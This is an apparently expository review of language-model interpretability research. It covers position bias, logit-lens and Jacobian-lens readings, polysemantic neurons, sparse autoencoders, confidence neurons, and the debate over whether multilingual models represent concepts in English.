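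Newer models depend much less on position. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20-document test with questions from another dataset. In English, the difference between the best and worst positions was 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in the original test. Part of the improvement may come from easier distractors, because Li and colleagues chose theirs at random, whereas the original test used the passages most relevant to the question. Most models still showed a mild U shape, and those that reason at length before answering performed more evenly across positions.

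The U shape may come from the tasks a model is trained on rather than from lost information. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a second paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, produced it by training models on a mix of tasks, some requiring recall over long spans and others recall of recent items. They also found that attention sinks contribute to the bias towards the beginning of the context.

### Lucky hits

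The first-correct layer has a statistical weakness that could produce an inverted U by itself: a top rank counts even if it happens by accident. If the chance of an accident is p at each of n early layers, and the layers are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of six layers independently has a 5% chance of giving the correct token by accident, about 26% of prompts (1 − 0.95⁶) would have a false first-correct layer. With a 2% chance per layer, about 11% would.

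These accidents widen the gap more when the real answer arrives later. Suppose the right token takes the lead for good at layer 7 when the evidence is at either end, and at layer 10 when it is in the middle. No refinement follows in either case, so the true gap is zero. If every earlier layer has a 5% chance of a lucky hit, an answer that really arrives at layer s has an average first-correct layer of

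(1 − 0.95^s) / 0.05

This gives 6.0 for layer 7 and 8.0 for layer 10. The average gap is about one layer at the ends and two in the middle. It doubles because a later answer leaves more layers in which the prediction can be correct by accident. This also makes the first-correct layers two layers apart instead of three.

A 5% rate would be far too high for a random token out of 50,257, but correct answers aren't random. The answer appears in the prompt, and a layer's prediction may simply repeat it. Some answers also begin with a common word such as "the", and Gupta and colleagues found that determiners first ranked top around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives around layer 20. However, neighbouring layers share most of their hidden state, so chance matches tend to occur in consecutive layers. If all six layers always agreed, the chance of a false first-correct layer would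 stay at 5%.

The rate of chance early hits is easy to estimate. For each prompt, a researcher can pick a wrong answer that is about as common as the right one and appears in the text equally often, then count how often it ranks top in the early layers. The researcher can also require the right token to stay on top for several layers before counting it. Yan and colleagues use a stricter measure that counts only the unbroken run of correct layers at the end of the model, so an isolated early hit doesn't affect it.

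### Separating length from position

Several of the five changes can be separated by choosing where to add text and what to add:

| Change to the prompt | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Add neutral text before the evidence | Distance from evidence to question, number of rivals | Total length, position of the evidence |
| Add neutral text after the evidence | Position of the evidence, number of rivals | Total length, distance to the question |
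| Move the evidence within the text | Total length, set of distractors | Position of the evidence, distance to the question |
| Replace neutral text with rival statements | Total length, position, distance | Competition |

The usual test is to move the evidence, but this changes both its position in the prompt and its distance from the question. If the settling layer rises when the evidence moves away from the question but doesn't change when neutral text is added before the evidence, distance is the more likely cause. The order of the distractors also matters. Liu and colleagues listed theirs from most to least relevant, so evidence at the beginning was next to the most relevant ones. When they randomized the order, accuracy fell slightly for evidence at the beginning and rose slightly elsewhere, but it still followed a U-shaped curve.

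Researchers disagree about what counts as neutral text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between a problem and its question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could still recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU exam problems word for word, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also dropped when they replaced the essays with blank space, and when they masked the added tokens so that the model couldn't attend to them, so they conclude that length alone lowers accuracy.

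The secret-code experiments suggest the opposite. With 32,000 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code 96% to 99% of the time when the filler was visible, but only 48% to 54% when Liu masked it. Masking leaves a long jump in the position numbers, and the model never saw such a jump in training. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% when the filler was visible neutral text, 53.9% when it was masked and 36.0% when it was blank space. Visible neutral text is therefore the best padding of the three, though length may still harm reasoning more than simple retrieval. Neither study used a lens, so the effect of such padding on the settling layer is still unmeasured.

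Padding doesn't control for uncertainty, because a long prompt may still leave the model less sure. Comparing only prompts that end with similar confidence, such as those where the right answer gets between 80% and 90%, can control for this. If mid-context answers still settle in later layers, low final confidence is not the whole explanation. But if the model is less confident because evidence in the middle is harder to use, matching on confidence removes part of the difference under study, so it is safer to report the results with and without matching.

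Wrong answers should be reported too. The right token never settles in these cases, but the answer the model actually gave still has a settling layer, and including it keeps every question in the comparison at every position. If wrong answers also settle later when the evidence is in the middle, the delay is not specific to finding the right answer. Gupta and colleagues found that, among right answers, the first token of a multi-token answer appeared later than a one-token answer. That difference disappeared when they used Gemini 2.5 to pick out wrong answers that still stated a fact.

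## Polysemantic neurons and mixtures of features

Even if "bug" remains the top prediction at a middle layer when a researcher varies the prompt's wording and length, the hidden state may contain no feature for bugs. A feature for crashes and another for insects could each raise the score of "bug" a little and together put it first. A similar problem arises when researchers decode a single neuron's output to find out what it does, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

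### Neurons, features and words

A neuron, in this sense, is one number inside an MLP. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the MLP multiplies that vector by the neuron's activation before adding it to the hidden state:

MLP output = n_1 v_1 + n_2 v_2 + … + a constant

A neuron's activation n_i depends on the text, but its output vector v_i is the same for every text. A polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated features of the text, such as software crashes and cricket matches.

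*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) says that superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, can cause polysemantic neurons but is not the same thing. Suppose two neurons store two features along the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but there is no superposition, because the two activations determine exactly how strong each feature is. Conversely, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that superposition can occur where there are no neurons, as in word embeddings.

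*Toy Models of Superposition* trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and as −0.81 along the other two. This overlap is called interference. The toy networks could filter out much of it when few features were present at once. The logit lens has no such filter, so interference along a token's row of the unembedding matrix changes that token's score.

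A polysemantic neuron is different from a polysemous word, which has several related meanings. A model could handle the two meanings of "mouse" with two neurons, one that responds only to rodents and one that responds only to computer equipment. A neuron that responds to both crashes and cricket is polysemantic even if no word in either kind of text is ambiguous.

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed ambiguous words through the layers of GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The hidden states for two senses of a word were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together, while the next-token predictions differed most in the final layers. Similar hidden states can therefore lead to quite different predictions.

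Some of the sentences make this weaker evidence about meaning. One example pairs "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". "River" and "deposit" come after "bank", so neither word can explain a difference between the models' two states at "bank". Predictions in the middle layers may also look alike partly because the logit lens decodes those layers badly.

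### One label for every trigger

To label a neuron, researchers often multiply its output vector by the unembedding matrix and list the tokens with the highest scores. If the neuron's activation is n, its direct contribution to the scores is

W_U (n v) = n (W_U v)

A positive n multiplies all these scores by the same factor. As Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) note in *Query Lens*, this cannot change their ranking, so the neuron always gets the same label. Suppose a neuron's output vector gives 2 to "bug" and 1 to "bat", and its activation is 3 on texts about crashes and 1.5 on texts about cricket. It adds 6 to "bug" and 3 to "bat" on the crash texts, and 3 and 1.5 on the cricket texts. "Bug" comes first both times, and the label doesn't show that the neuron also responds to cricket. On cricket texts, other neurons may cancel the unwanted "bug".

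Interpreting a neuron by the texts that activate it most can also mislead, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, and used "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of its final hidden state rather than a number inside an MLP.

The researchers took 624,712 sentences from four datasets and, for a given coordinate, looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that produced the highest values. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked what songs meant. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Anyone using only one of these datasets would have had a clear and apparently well-supported account of the neuron.

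Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or random:

| Sentences chosen by | Sets where both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest value of a neuron | 20 of 25 |
| Highest value along a random direction | 27 of 33 |
| Random choice | 4 of 29 |

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions produced patterns as readily as neurons did, so finding a pattern for a neuron was not evidence that the model used that neuron to represent it.

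Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this largely to the geometry of BERT's hidden-state space. Each dataset occupied its own region, and sentences with similar meanings lay close together. The sentences furthest along any direction within one region are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common, while the same direction in another region leads to a different group. Some directions did have a consistent meaning across datasets, but many fewer than a single dataset suggested. The frequency of a word rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased for 27% of the word–neuron pairs tested in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages. Only 7% of pairs showed a steady trend in both.

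BERT is outdated, but the problem applies to any study that draws its prompts from one source. A researcher who tests a "software bug" neuron only on programming questions cannot discover that it also responds to cricket. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every such interpretation on several datasets.

### When two features make a third word win

Polysemantic neurons are not the only source of ambiguity. Even if every feature had a single, clear meaning, a reading could mix several of them. Take two features that add these amounts to the scores of three tokens:

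| | "bug" | "crash" | "insect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 (software failures) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Feature 2 (insects) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Both together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Feature 1 alone ranks "crash" first, and feature 2 alone ranks "insect" first. Together they rank "bug" first, and it gets 58% of the probability if these are the only three tokens. The final normalisation changes the percentages but not the order.

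"Bug" can still score highest when the two features differ in strength. If feature 2 keeps its strength and feature 1 has s times the strength shown, the scores are 2s + 2 for "bug", 3s for "crash" and 3 for "insect", so "bug" scores highest whenever s is between 0.5 and 2.

A mixture of features can also look like a model revising its prediction. Suppose that feature 1 enters the hidden state at layer 8 and feature 2, which represents insects, enters at layer 12. The top token is "crash" from layer 8 to layer 11 and "bug" from layer 12 on. If "bug" is the right answer, its first-correct layer is 12, although the only change at that layer was the addition of the insect feature.

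The scores alone can't rule out a third feature, for software bugs, that adds (4, 3, 3) by itself. Changing the prompt can help distinguish this from a mixture. Suppose the text is about a computer game that keeps failing, in which players run an ant colony. If the reading is a mixture, replacing the ants with horses should remove feature 2 and leave "crash" on top. If there is a single feature for software bugs, "bug" should stay on top. The test is more reliable when the prompts are closely matched, since the new wording may also add or remove other features.

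### Splitting a score into features

*Sparse Readout Prism* offers a way to look inside a score without changing the prompt. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each vector in a collection from a few directions in a large dictionary. Here the vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix. The method has four steps:

1. Learn the dictionary. The autoencoder writes each token's row as w = μ + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + r. Here μ is the average row, each d_i is a feature direction, each z_i is that feature's weight in the row, and r is the residual, the part that the dictionary fails to rebuild. For Qwen3.5-2B, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which each row can use at most 256.
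2. Choose a comparison. For "bug" minus "insect", subtract the weights of one row from those of the other. This gives a number β_i for each feature, and the average row cancels.
3. Measure how far the decoded state points along each feature direction. This is the dot product p_i of the state with d_i.
4. Multiply the two numbers. The signed contribution of feature i is β_i p_i. A positive contribution favours "bug" and a negative one favours "insect". The contributions plus the residual's share add up exactly to the difference in scores.

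For example, suppose the dictionary has two features at right angles, "defect" and "insect life". The row for "bug" has weights 2 and 1, and the row for "insect" has weights 0 and 3, so β is 2 for "defect" and −2 for "insect life". A state that measures 5 along "defect" and 1 along "insect life" gives contributions of 10 and −2. "Bug" therefore leads "insect" by 8, entirely because of its software sense.

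In the paper's example of the programmer who reproduced a crash, "bug" leads "insect" by 20.37. The features account for 20.43 and the residual for −0.06. The leading features include one associated with words such as "defect" and "flaw", one with "crash" and "panic", and one with "debug". After "The child watched a tiny crawling", "bug" leads "error" by 7.7, with support from features for mosquitoes and bees. The residual is larger in this case, at 1.4.

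The choice of comparison affects which features stand out. Subtracting the score of "insect" cancels or reverses much of what "bug" and "insect" have in common, which makes it easier for software features to lead. A test on many ambiguous words gives better evidence, because it looks at the score of one word across contexts. For each sense of a word, the researchers chose the eight features whose contributions best distinguished that sense in training examples. They then assigned each new example to the sense whose eight features contributed most. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over senses so that common ones don't dominate:

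| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| The same, with shuffled training labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| All feature contributions | 94.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| The whole decoded state | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |

The shuffled labels show that choosing eight features from so many couldn't produce good results by luck. The last row shows that the state already distinguished the senses. The method keeps most of that information and expresses it in features that a person can inspect. The test doesn't show that the model was about to output the word, because it scored the word regardless of its rank, and the median rank in Qwen3.5-2B was 174.

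A chart of the five or six largest contributions also leaves out much of the total. In Qwen3.5-2B, it typically took 76 features to account for 80% of the total size of the contributions. The rebuilt scores are least reliable when two tokens are nearly tied. Across 8,009 comparisons in six models, the paper counted a rebuilt difference as accurate if it favoured the right token and was off by less than half. The rebuilt difference was accurate in 23% of comparisons where the two scores were closest and 97% where they were furthest apart.

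A dictionary can also rebuild the rows well and still change the model's predictions. For Gemma-4-E2B, the larger of two dictionaries captured 83% of the variation in the rows, but replacing the unembedding matrix with the rebuilt version preserved the top token on only 33% of states. The smaller dictionary captured less of the variation but preserved the top token on 62% of states. Dictionaries of the same relative size for the Qwen3.5 models preserved it on about 89% to 90%.

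The features depend on the random seed, the number that sets the starting point for training. The researchers trained three dictionaries for Qwen3.5-2B that differed only in their seeds. After they matched each feature with its closest counterpart in another dictionary, the average cosine similarity was only 0.31 to 0.34. The themes were more stable, since each dictionary recovered about 75% of the tokens shared by the other two for one side of a comparison. It is therefore safer to say that software-related features support "bug" than to attach importance to one numbered feature.

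Nor can the method settle whether a state contains one feature or a mixture of two, since identical states always get the same breakdown.

### Features that act through later layers

*Sparse Readout Prism* explains the score a state gets at the current layer, but a feature can affect the answer mainly through how later layers process it. Lee and colleagues studied this later effect using sparse autoencoders trained on hidden states, which is the more common use of the technique. Each learned feature adds a direction v to the state and is usually labeled using W_U v, as neurons are.

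Treat each layer as a single update whose response to a small change is the Jacobian J. If two layers follow, the total effect of the feature on the final state is approximately

(I + J_2)(I + J_1) v = v + J_1 v + J_2 v + J_2 J_1 v

The first term is the direct effect, which travels along the residual connection unchanged. The other three are indirect effects, in which a later layer reads the feature and writes something new. Query Lens keeps all four terms, whereas the logit lens keeps only the first. Query Lens resembles the Jacobian lens but uses the Jacobian on a particular text rather than an average over many.

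For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the logit lens gives unrelated fragments such as "resil", "SCP" and "Hots", while Query Lens gives "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests". A second version of Query Lens works backwards from the feature to find the input tokens that activate it.

Lee and colleagues tested the labels by strengthening features on neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and recording the 25 tokens that rose most. In GPT-2 Small, the logit lens's top 25 tokens included 12.6% of these and Query Lens's included 15.2%. In Qwen-3-1.7B, the figures were 8.3% and 9.4%. The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens, probably because it was trained on whole states, each a sum of many features, rather than on single features.

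The improvement was much larger for the tokens that activate a feature. In GPT-2 Small, the backward version identified 39.3% of them, compared with 11.7% for the better of two logit-lens versions. But in every model tested, even Query Lens missed about 85% or more of the tokens that a feature promotes. A label can therefore be coherent, and clearly better than gibberish, but still be a poor prediction of what the feature does.

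### Neurons that change confidence

Some neurons have a large effect on the output even though their vectors barely favour any token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) traces this effect to the final normalisation. In GPT-2 Small, hidden states have 768 dimensions, but the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen directions to nearly zero. Certain neurons in the last layer write large vectors almost entirely along these directions.

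We can show this by adding a third number to the toy model's states and a zero to each of its unembedding rows, so that the third number affects no token directly. The state (7, 1, 0) gives "Paris" 81%. When a neuron adds (0, 0, 10), normalisation shrinks the other two numbers and "Paris" falls to 64%, though the ranking stays the same. Decoding the neuron's vector alone doesn't reveal this effect, because it gives every token a score of zero.

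To test whether real neurons work this way, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average activation and measured the change in the model's prediction error, then repeated the experiment with the normalisation's scale held fixed. Fixing the scale removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it, for six suspected confidence neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found confidence neurons in several model families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

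One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small becomes more active when a text repeats itself. Repetition makes the next token easy to predict, and the neuron makes the model less certain, which limits the damage when a confident prediction is wrong. Preventing the neuron from rising above its earlier average activation reduced the entropy of the output, a measure of uncertainty, by up to 70%. Such a neuron can lower the probability of "Paris" in the last layer by making the model less confident in general. A researcher who saw the drop might mistakenly look for a rival answer or a feature that suppresses "Paris".

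Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that raise or lower the probability of tokens according to how common they are. One such neuron in Pythia 410M brought the model's output closer to ordinary word frequencies. The model tended to give common tokens more probability than their frequency justified, and the neuron lowered their probability. The neuron's vector favours rare tokens, so its label suggests only that it pushes the model towards unusual words.

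### Concepts longer than one token

A vocabulary label is also limited when a concept takes several tokens to write, because one token may not identify the concept. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a description of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and "black hole" is the natural intermediate step. At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, but the same token would appear if the state contained "black coffee" or just the colour.

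The method, Concept Lens, works in two stages. First, it takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens as possible first tokens and has the model complete each one in the context of the prompt, which produces candidates such as "black hole". Then it puts each candidate into an unrelated, fixed text, extracts the direction that the candidate adds to later hidden states, and compares this direction with the original hidden state. The second stage is important because the model can complete "black" as "black hole" from the prompt alone, even if the original state did not contain that concept.

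The researchers tested the method on 2,400 prompts with known intermediate concepts, using five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The right concept reached the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when the clues came from the Jacobian lens, and for 54.5% when they came from another token lens, the R-lens. An earlier method that compares states with a fixed list of concepts succeeded on 21.7%. A prompt counted as a success if the method succeeded at any layer in a chosen middle range, so these figures are higher than they would be for one layer picked in advance.

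Most failures came from the first stage. When the right concept was added to the list of candidates, it reached the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and lens. So if a concept is missing from the results, it was most likely never on the list.

### Sparse autoencoders as a remedy

Sparse autoencoders trained on hidden states address polysemanticity more directly than any vocabulary label does. They replace neurons with a larger set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once, and these features usually have clearer meanings. In the mixture example, the features for software failures and insects would both be active in a good autoencoder, even though the top token was "bug".

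A feature with a clear meaning can still have a misleading label. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) examined 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. It tested whether each feature's top logit-lens tokens activated the feature, and whether they became more likely when the feature was stronger. Few features did well on both measures. In the first half of the network, the tokens mostly matched what activated the feature, and in the last third they mostly matched what the feature promoted. In the layers between, they often matched neither.

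For instance, the label of one layer-8 feature consisted of variants of "primary". The feature was active on the word "primary", but strengthening it did not make the model write that word. When the feature was strengthened heavily, the model repeated "school", as if it had just read "primary". This label therefore describes what the model has read. The top tokens of a layer-22 feature labelled "hair" had no overlap with the words that activated it, but strengthening the feature made the model write about hair, so its label describes what the model may write.

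This distinction is useful when steering a model towards chosen concepts by strengthening features. Arad and colleagues report two- to threefold improvements from discarding features that don't promote their own labels, but part of that gain was present before they discarded any. On an outside benchmark, an earlier study had scored 0.191 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 0.140 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues' version scored 0.293 and 0.387 before filtering, and 0.546 and 0.470 after it, so the filter itself improved the scores by about 86% and 21%. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

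Autoencoders also rely on the assumption that few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues note that when too many are active, several combinations can fit the same state. The autoencoder still returns one combination, and which one it returns can depend on the size of the dictionary, how strongly training favors few active features, and the random seed. For example, a larger dictionary might contain a single feature for software bugs, while a smaller one has to combine two broader features.

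Autoencoders are therefore a better starting point than neurons, but their features are hypotheses about the model. For "bug", a researcher could train several autoencoders with different seeds and sizes and see whether they learn the same two features. Replacing the ants with horses should then switch off the insect feature and leave the software feature active. If the autoencoders learn different features, or if the part of the state they fail to reconstruct contributes as much to the score of "bug" as the features do, the mixture is only one possible explanation.

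## Do English tokens in the middle layers show that a model thinks in English?

When a language model translates the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens often shows the English word "flower" in the middle layers. Many people conclude that models trained mostly on English think in English and translate their answers at the last moment, but several other explanations also fit. "Fleur" could bring up "flower" by association, or the decoder could favour English words. The state could also contain one feature for flowers and another for the output language, and their sum could happen to decode as an English word.

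"Thinking in English" can also mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What can test it |
|---|---|
| The decoded tokens are English | Readings from a lens |
| The representation is closer to English | Comparisons of hidden states that don't rely on the lens |
| The computation depends on English | Changes to whatever is specifically English in the state |

### The detour through "flower"

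The dispute began with *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which applied the logit lens to the Llama-2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. The researchers used three kinds of prompt. Translation prompts gave four French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word for the model to translate. Repetition prompts had the same layout, but the model only had to copy a Chinese word. Cloze prompts left out a word, as in a Chinese version of "A ___ is used to play sports like soccer and basketball". The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations, so the lens gave a probability for each version directly.

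On translation and cloze prompts, models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all showed the same pattern. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese nor the English word got noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply and then declined, and the Chinese word took over in about the last five layers. On repetition prompts, where the model only had to copy, the Chinese word rose alongside the English one. With French, German and Russian, English mostly came first even on repetition prompts.

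The translation prompts contained no English, so the model was not echoing English words from them. It is harder to rule out that a word brings up its English equivalent by association, whether or not the task needs it. Copying a word doesn't require translating it, yet the English version still appeared. Wendler and colleagues suggest instead that the model has to understand the prompt before it can tell that the task is to copy. Asking for something unrelated to the word's meaning, such as the grammatical gender of "fleur", would test this. If "flower" appeared just as strongly, association would be enough to explain it.

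The researchers deliberately avoided the tuned lens, because its pull towards the final output, here Chinese, could hide a real English phase.

To interpret the English phase, Wendler and colleagues measured how well each state in the 70-billion-parameter model lined up with the rows of the unembedding matrix, relative to how well the rows line up with one another. This "token energy" stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, just as the readings switched from English to Chinese. Most of a middle-layer state therefore pointed in directions that have little effect on any token's score. They concluded that the model's internal common language "is not English but concepts", and that these concepts lean towards English.

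Later papers have drawn opposite conclusions from this result. *LinguaMap* (2026) takes it as confirmation that models like Llama-2 reason in an English-based space. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) take it as evidence for a space not tied to any language, a view they argue against.

A toy model shows how English can appear in the readings without any translation into English. The first number in a state is the strength of the concept of a flower, and the second is the output language, with positive values for Chinese. The unembedding rows are (1.2, −0.5) for "flower" and (0.8, 1) for its Chinese equivalent, 花. A middle-layer state of (5, 0) contains the concept but no language. Without normalisation, it scores 6 for "flower" and 4 for 花, so "flower" gets 88% of the probability if these are the only two tokens. Later layers add the language, making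 the state (5, 2). The scores become 5 and 6, and 花 leads with 73%. The readings change from English to Chinese even though the middle-layer state contained only the concept and the later layers only added the output language.

### Training data or architecture

English tokens also appear when models write freely. Schut and colleagues had four models each generate 720 sentences, then checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared among the tokens the logit lens decoded. In Mandarin, the equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which its developers trained on 23 languages. For European languages, some matches are ambiguous because the word is spelled the same in English, like "water" in Dutch.

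Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first. For example, while Llama was writing a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before "eau", "lac" and "soleil". In Llama and Aya, the English equivalents of determiners and prepositions seldom appeared. This counts against the simplest form of decoder bias, because a lens that was just biased towards common English tokens should show "the" and "of" more readily than "lake".

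If English appears because of the training data, changing the data should change the decoded language. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, tested this by comparing three models with about 13 billion parameters:

| Model | Training text | Main language decoded on Japanese cloze prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
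| Swallow | Llama-2, then further training on 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp-3 | 45.8% English and 48.6% Japanese from the start | Japanese |

Comparing Llama-2 with Swallow is more informative than comparing it with LLM-jp-3, because Swallow started from Llama-2's weights. LLM-jp-3 was developed separately and could differ in other ways, such as how its tokenizer splits Japanese words. Wendler and colleagues found a weaker English phase for words that were single tokens, so a tokenizer with more whole Japanese words could weaken it too. All three models are transformers, but only Llama-2 showed mainly English, so the architecture doesn't force a model's middle layers to decode as English.

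The Japanese-trained models even produced Japanese tokens when neither the prompt nor the answer was in Japanese. When LLM-jp-3 translated the French "préparation" into Chinese, its middle layers gave 準備, the Japanese spelling, before the simplified Chinese 准备. Swallow's middle layers gave a mix of 準備 and the English fragment "prepar". But 準備 is also the traditional Chinese spelling, so these tokens may not be Japanese. Shared spellings also complicate the evidence for English. Zhong and colleagues found an unexpectedly high probability for English in a model trained on a balanced mix of French and English, and they attribute it to words that exist in both languages.

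In another test, they asked questions in Japanese about "our country" without naming the country. When the question was about the country's official language, Llama-2's middle layers gave tokens for "English", and its final answer was also English. The Japanese-trained models moved to "Japanese" much earlier. This is a difference in content and not only in vocabulary, because "English" and "Japanese" are different answers in any language. But a model can default to answers about the United States without thinking in English, and the test had only 49 questions.

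The comparison also doesn't show where in the model the change happened. Training on Japanese alters the unembedding matrix as well as the layers that produce the hidden states. The model's representation of the concept could stay the same while the matrix's rows for Japanese tokens come to match it better.

### The text used to fit a lens

The text used to fit a lens can also determine the language of the tokens it decodes. *Sparse Readout Prism* tested this on Ministral-3-8B by fitting some Jacobian lenses on English text and others on Chinese text, with 100 texts of 128 tokens for each lens. It then used all the lenses to decode the same hidden states, taken from the last position of each of 80 prompts.

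| Lenses compared on Ministral | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Two English lenses | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Two Chinese lenses | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

Each percentage is the share of prompts on which the two lenses gave different top tokens. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language nearly always agreed, so sampling variation can't explain the disagreement between lenses fitted on different languages.

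On Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51% to 80% of prompts, depending on the layer, and the rates were similar with 300 texts per lens. The English and German lenses disagreed on 27% to 87% of prompts, even though the two languages share a script and the test left out words that look alike in both. English and Chinese lenses fitted by regression, which are closer to the tuned lens, disagreed on 24% to 94% of prompts.

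In one example, the prompt is a Chinese statement that Beijing is the capital of China, followed by a request for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English-fitted lens gives "London" and the Chinese-fitted one gives 伦敦, the Chinese name for London. Both lenses decode the same state, so the difference between the two tokens can't come from the model.

This is probably because a Jacobian lens averages the effects of a small change to the model's internal state over the texts used to fit the lens. Strengthening the idea of London makes the model more likely to write "London" in an English text and 伦敦 in a Chinese one. A lens fitted on English texts therefore shows roughly what the state would lead the model to write in an English text.

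The paper also split the score of each lens's top token into features of the unembedding matrix, which are the same for both lenses. One feature contributed most to both "London" and 伦敦. At that layer of Qwen, the two lenses gave different top tokens on 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to both tokens on 75%. Across all the layers tested, when the tokens differed, the top feature still matched in 44% of cases on Qwen and 60% to 61% on Ministral. The two lenses therefore often gave different words for the same concept. The top feature matched less often in earlier layers, falling to 26% of prompts at layer 21 of Qwen, so there the fitting text may have changed more than just the language.

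These results affect how to interpret an example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which a Chinese prompt asked Claude for the opposite of 小 ("small"). In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the correct answer, 大. The paper comments that the model "in some sense" thinks in English. But the lens was fitted on text resembling the model's training data, which was presumably mostly English, so English tokens were likely to appear even if the state favoured neither language. Refitting the lens on Chinese text would show how much of the English remains.

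The plain logit lens is not fitted to any text, so this finding does not by itself overturn the Llama-2 results or the other logit-lens results, including the comparison with Japanese-trained models. The logit lens can still be biased towards English because it uses the unembedding matrix, which Llama-2 learned from mostly English text.

### Is the state itself closer to English?

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda expects an English word and its translation to have similar rows in the unembedding matrix, differing mainly by a direction for the language. The English rows may also be slightly longer because English tokens are more common, which would put too many English words among the highest scores.

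If the toy model's rows are changed to (1.2, −0.6) for "flower" and (0.8, 0.4) for 花, the state (5, 0) still scores 6 for "flower" and 4 for 花, and "flower" still gets 88%. But the state is now at the same angle to both rows, and "flower" leads only because its row is 1.5 times as long. The original rows were almost equal in length, and the state was at a smaller angle to "flower". Dividing each row by its length before decoding distinguishes the two cases, because "flower" then ties with 花 under the new rows but still leads under the original ones.

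Wendler and colleagues reported that the rows of the largest Llama-2 had an average length of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.23. Those figures cover all tokens together, so they don't show whether the rows for English tokens were longer.

Another approach leaves out the unembedding matrix. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, collected hidden states from texts in many languages and fitted a Gaussian mixture model at each layer. The mixture model describes each language's states as a bell-shaped cloud and estimates which cloud a new state most likely belongs to. They compared this method with the logit lens and the tuned lens on exam questions in ten non-English languages.

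The three methods gave different results for the same states. The logit lens gave English the most probability. The tuned lens moved probability to the language of the question, as expected from its training. The mixture model also gave English much less probability than the logit lens, particularly between halfway and three quarters of the way through the network. In Llama-3.1, the logit lens still showed a strong English component there, while the mixture model already favoured the language of the question.

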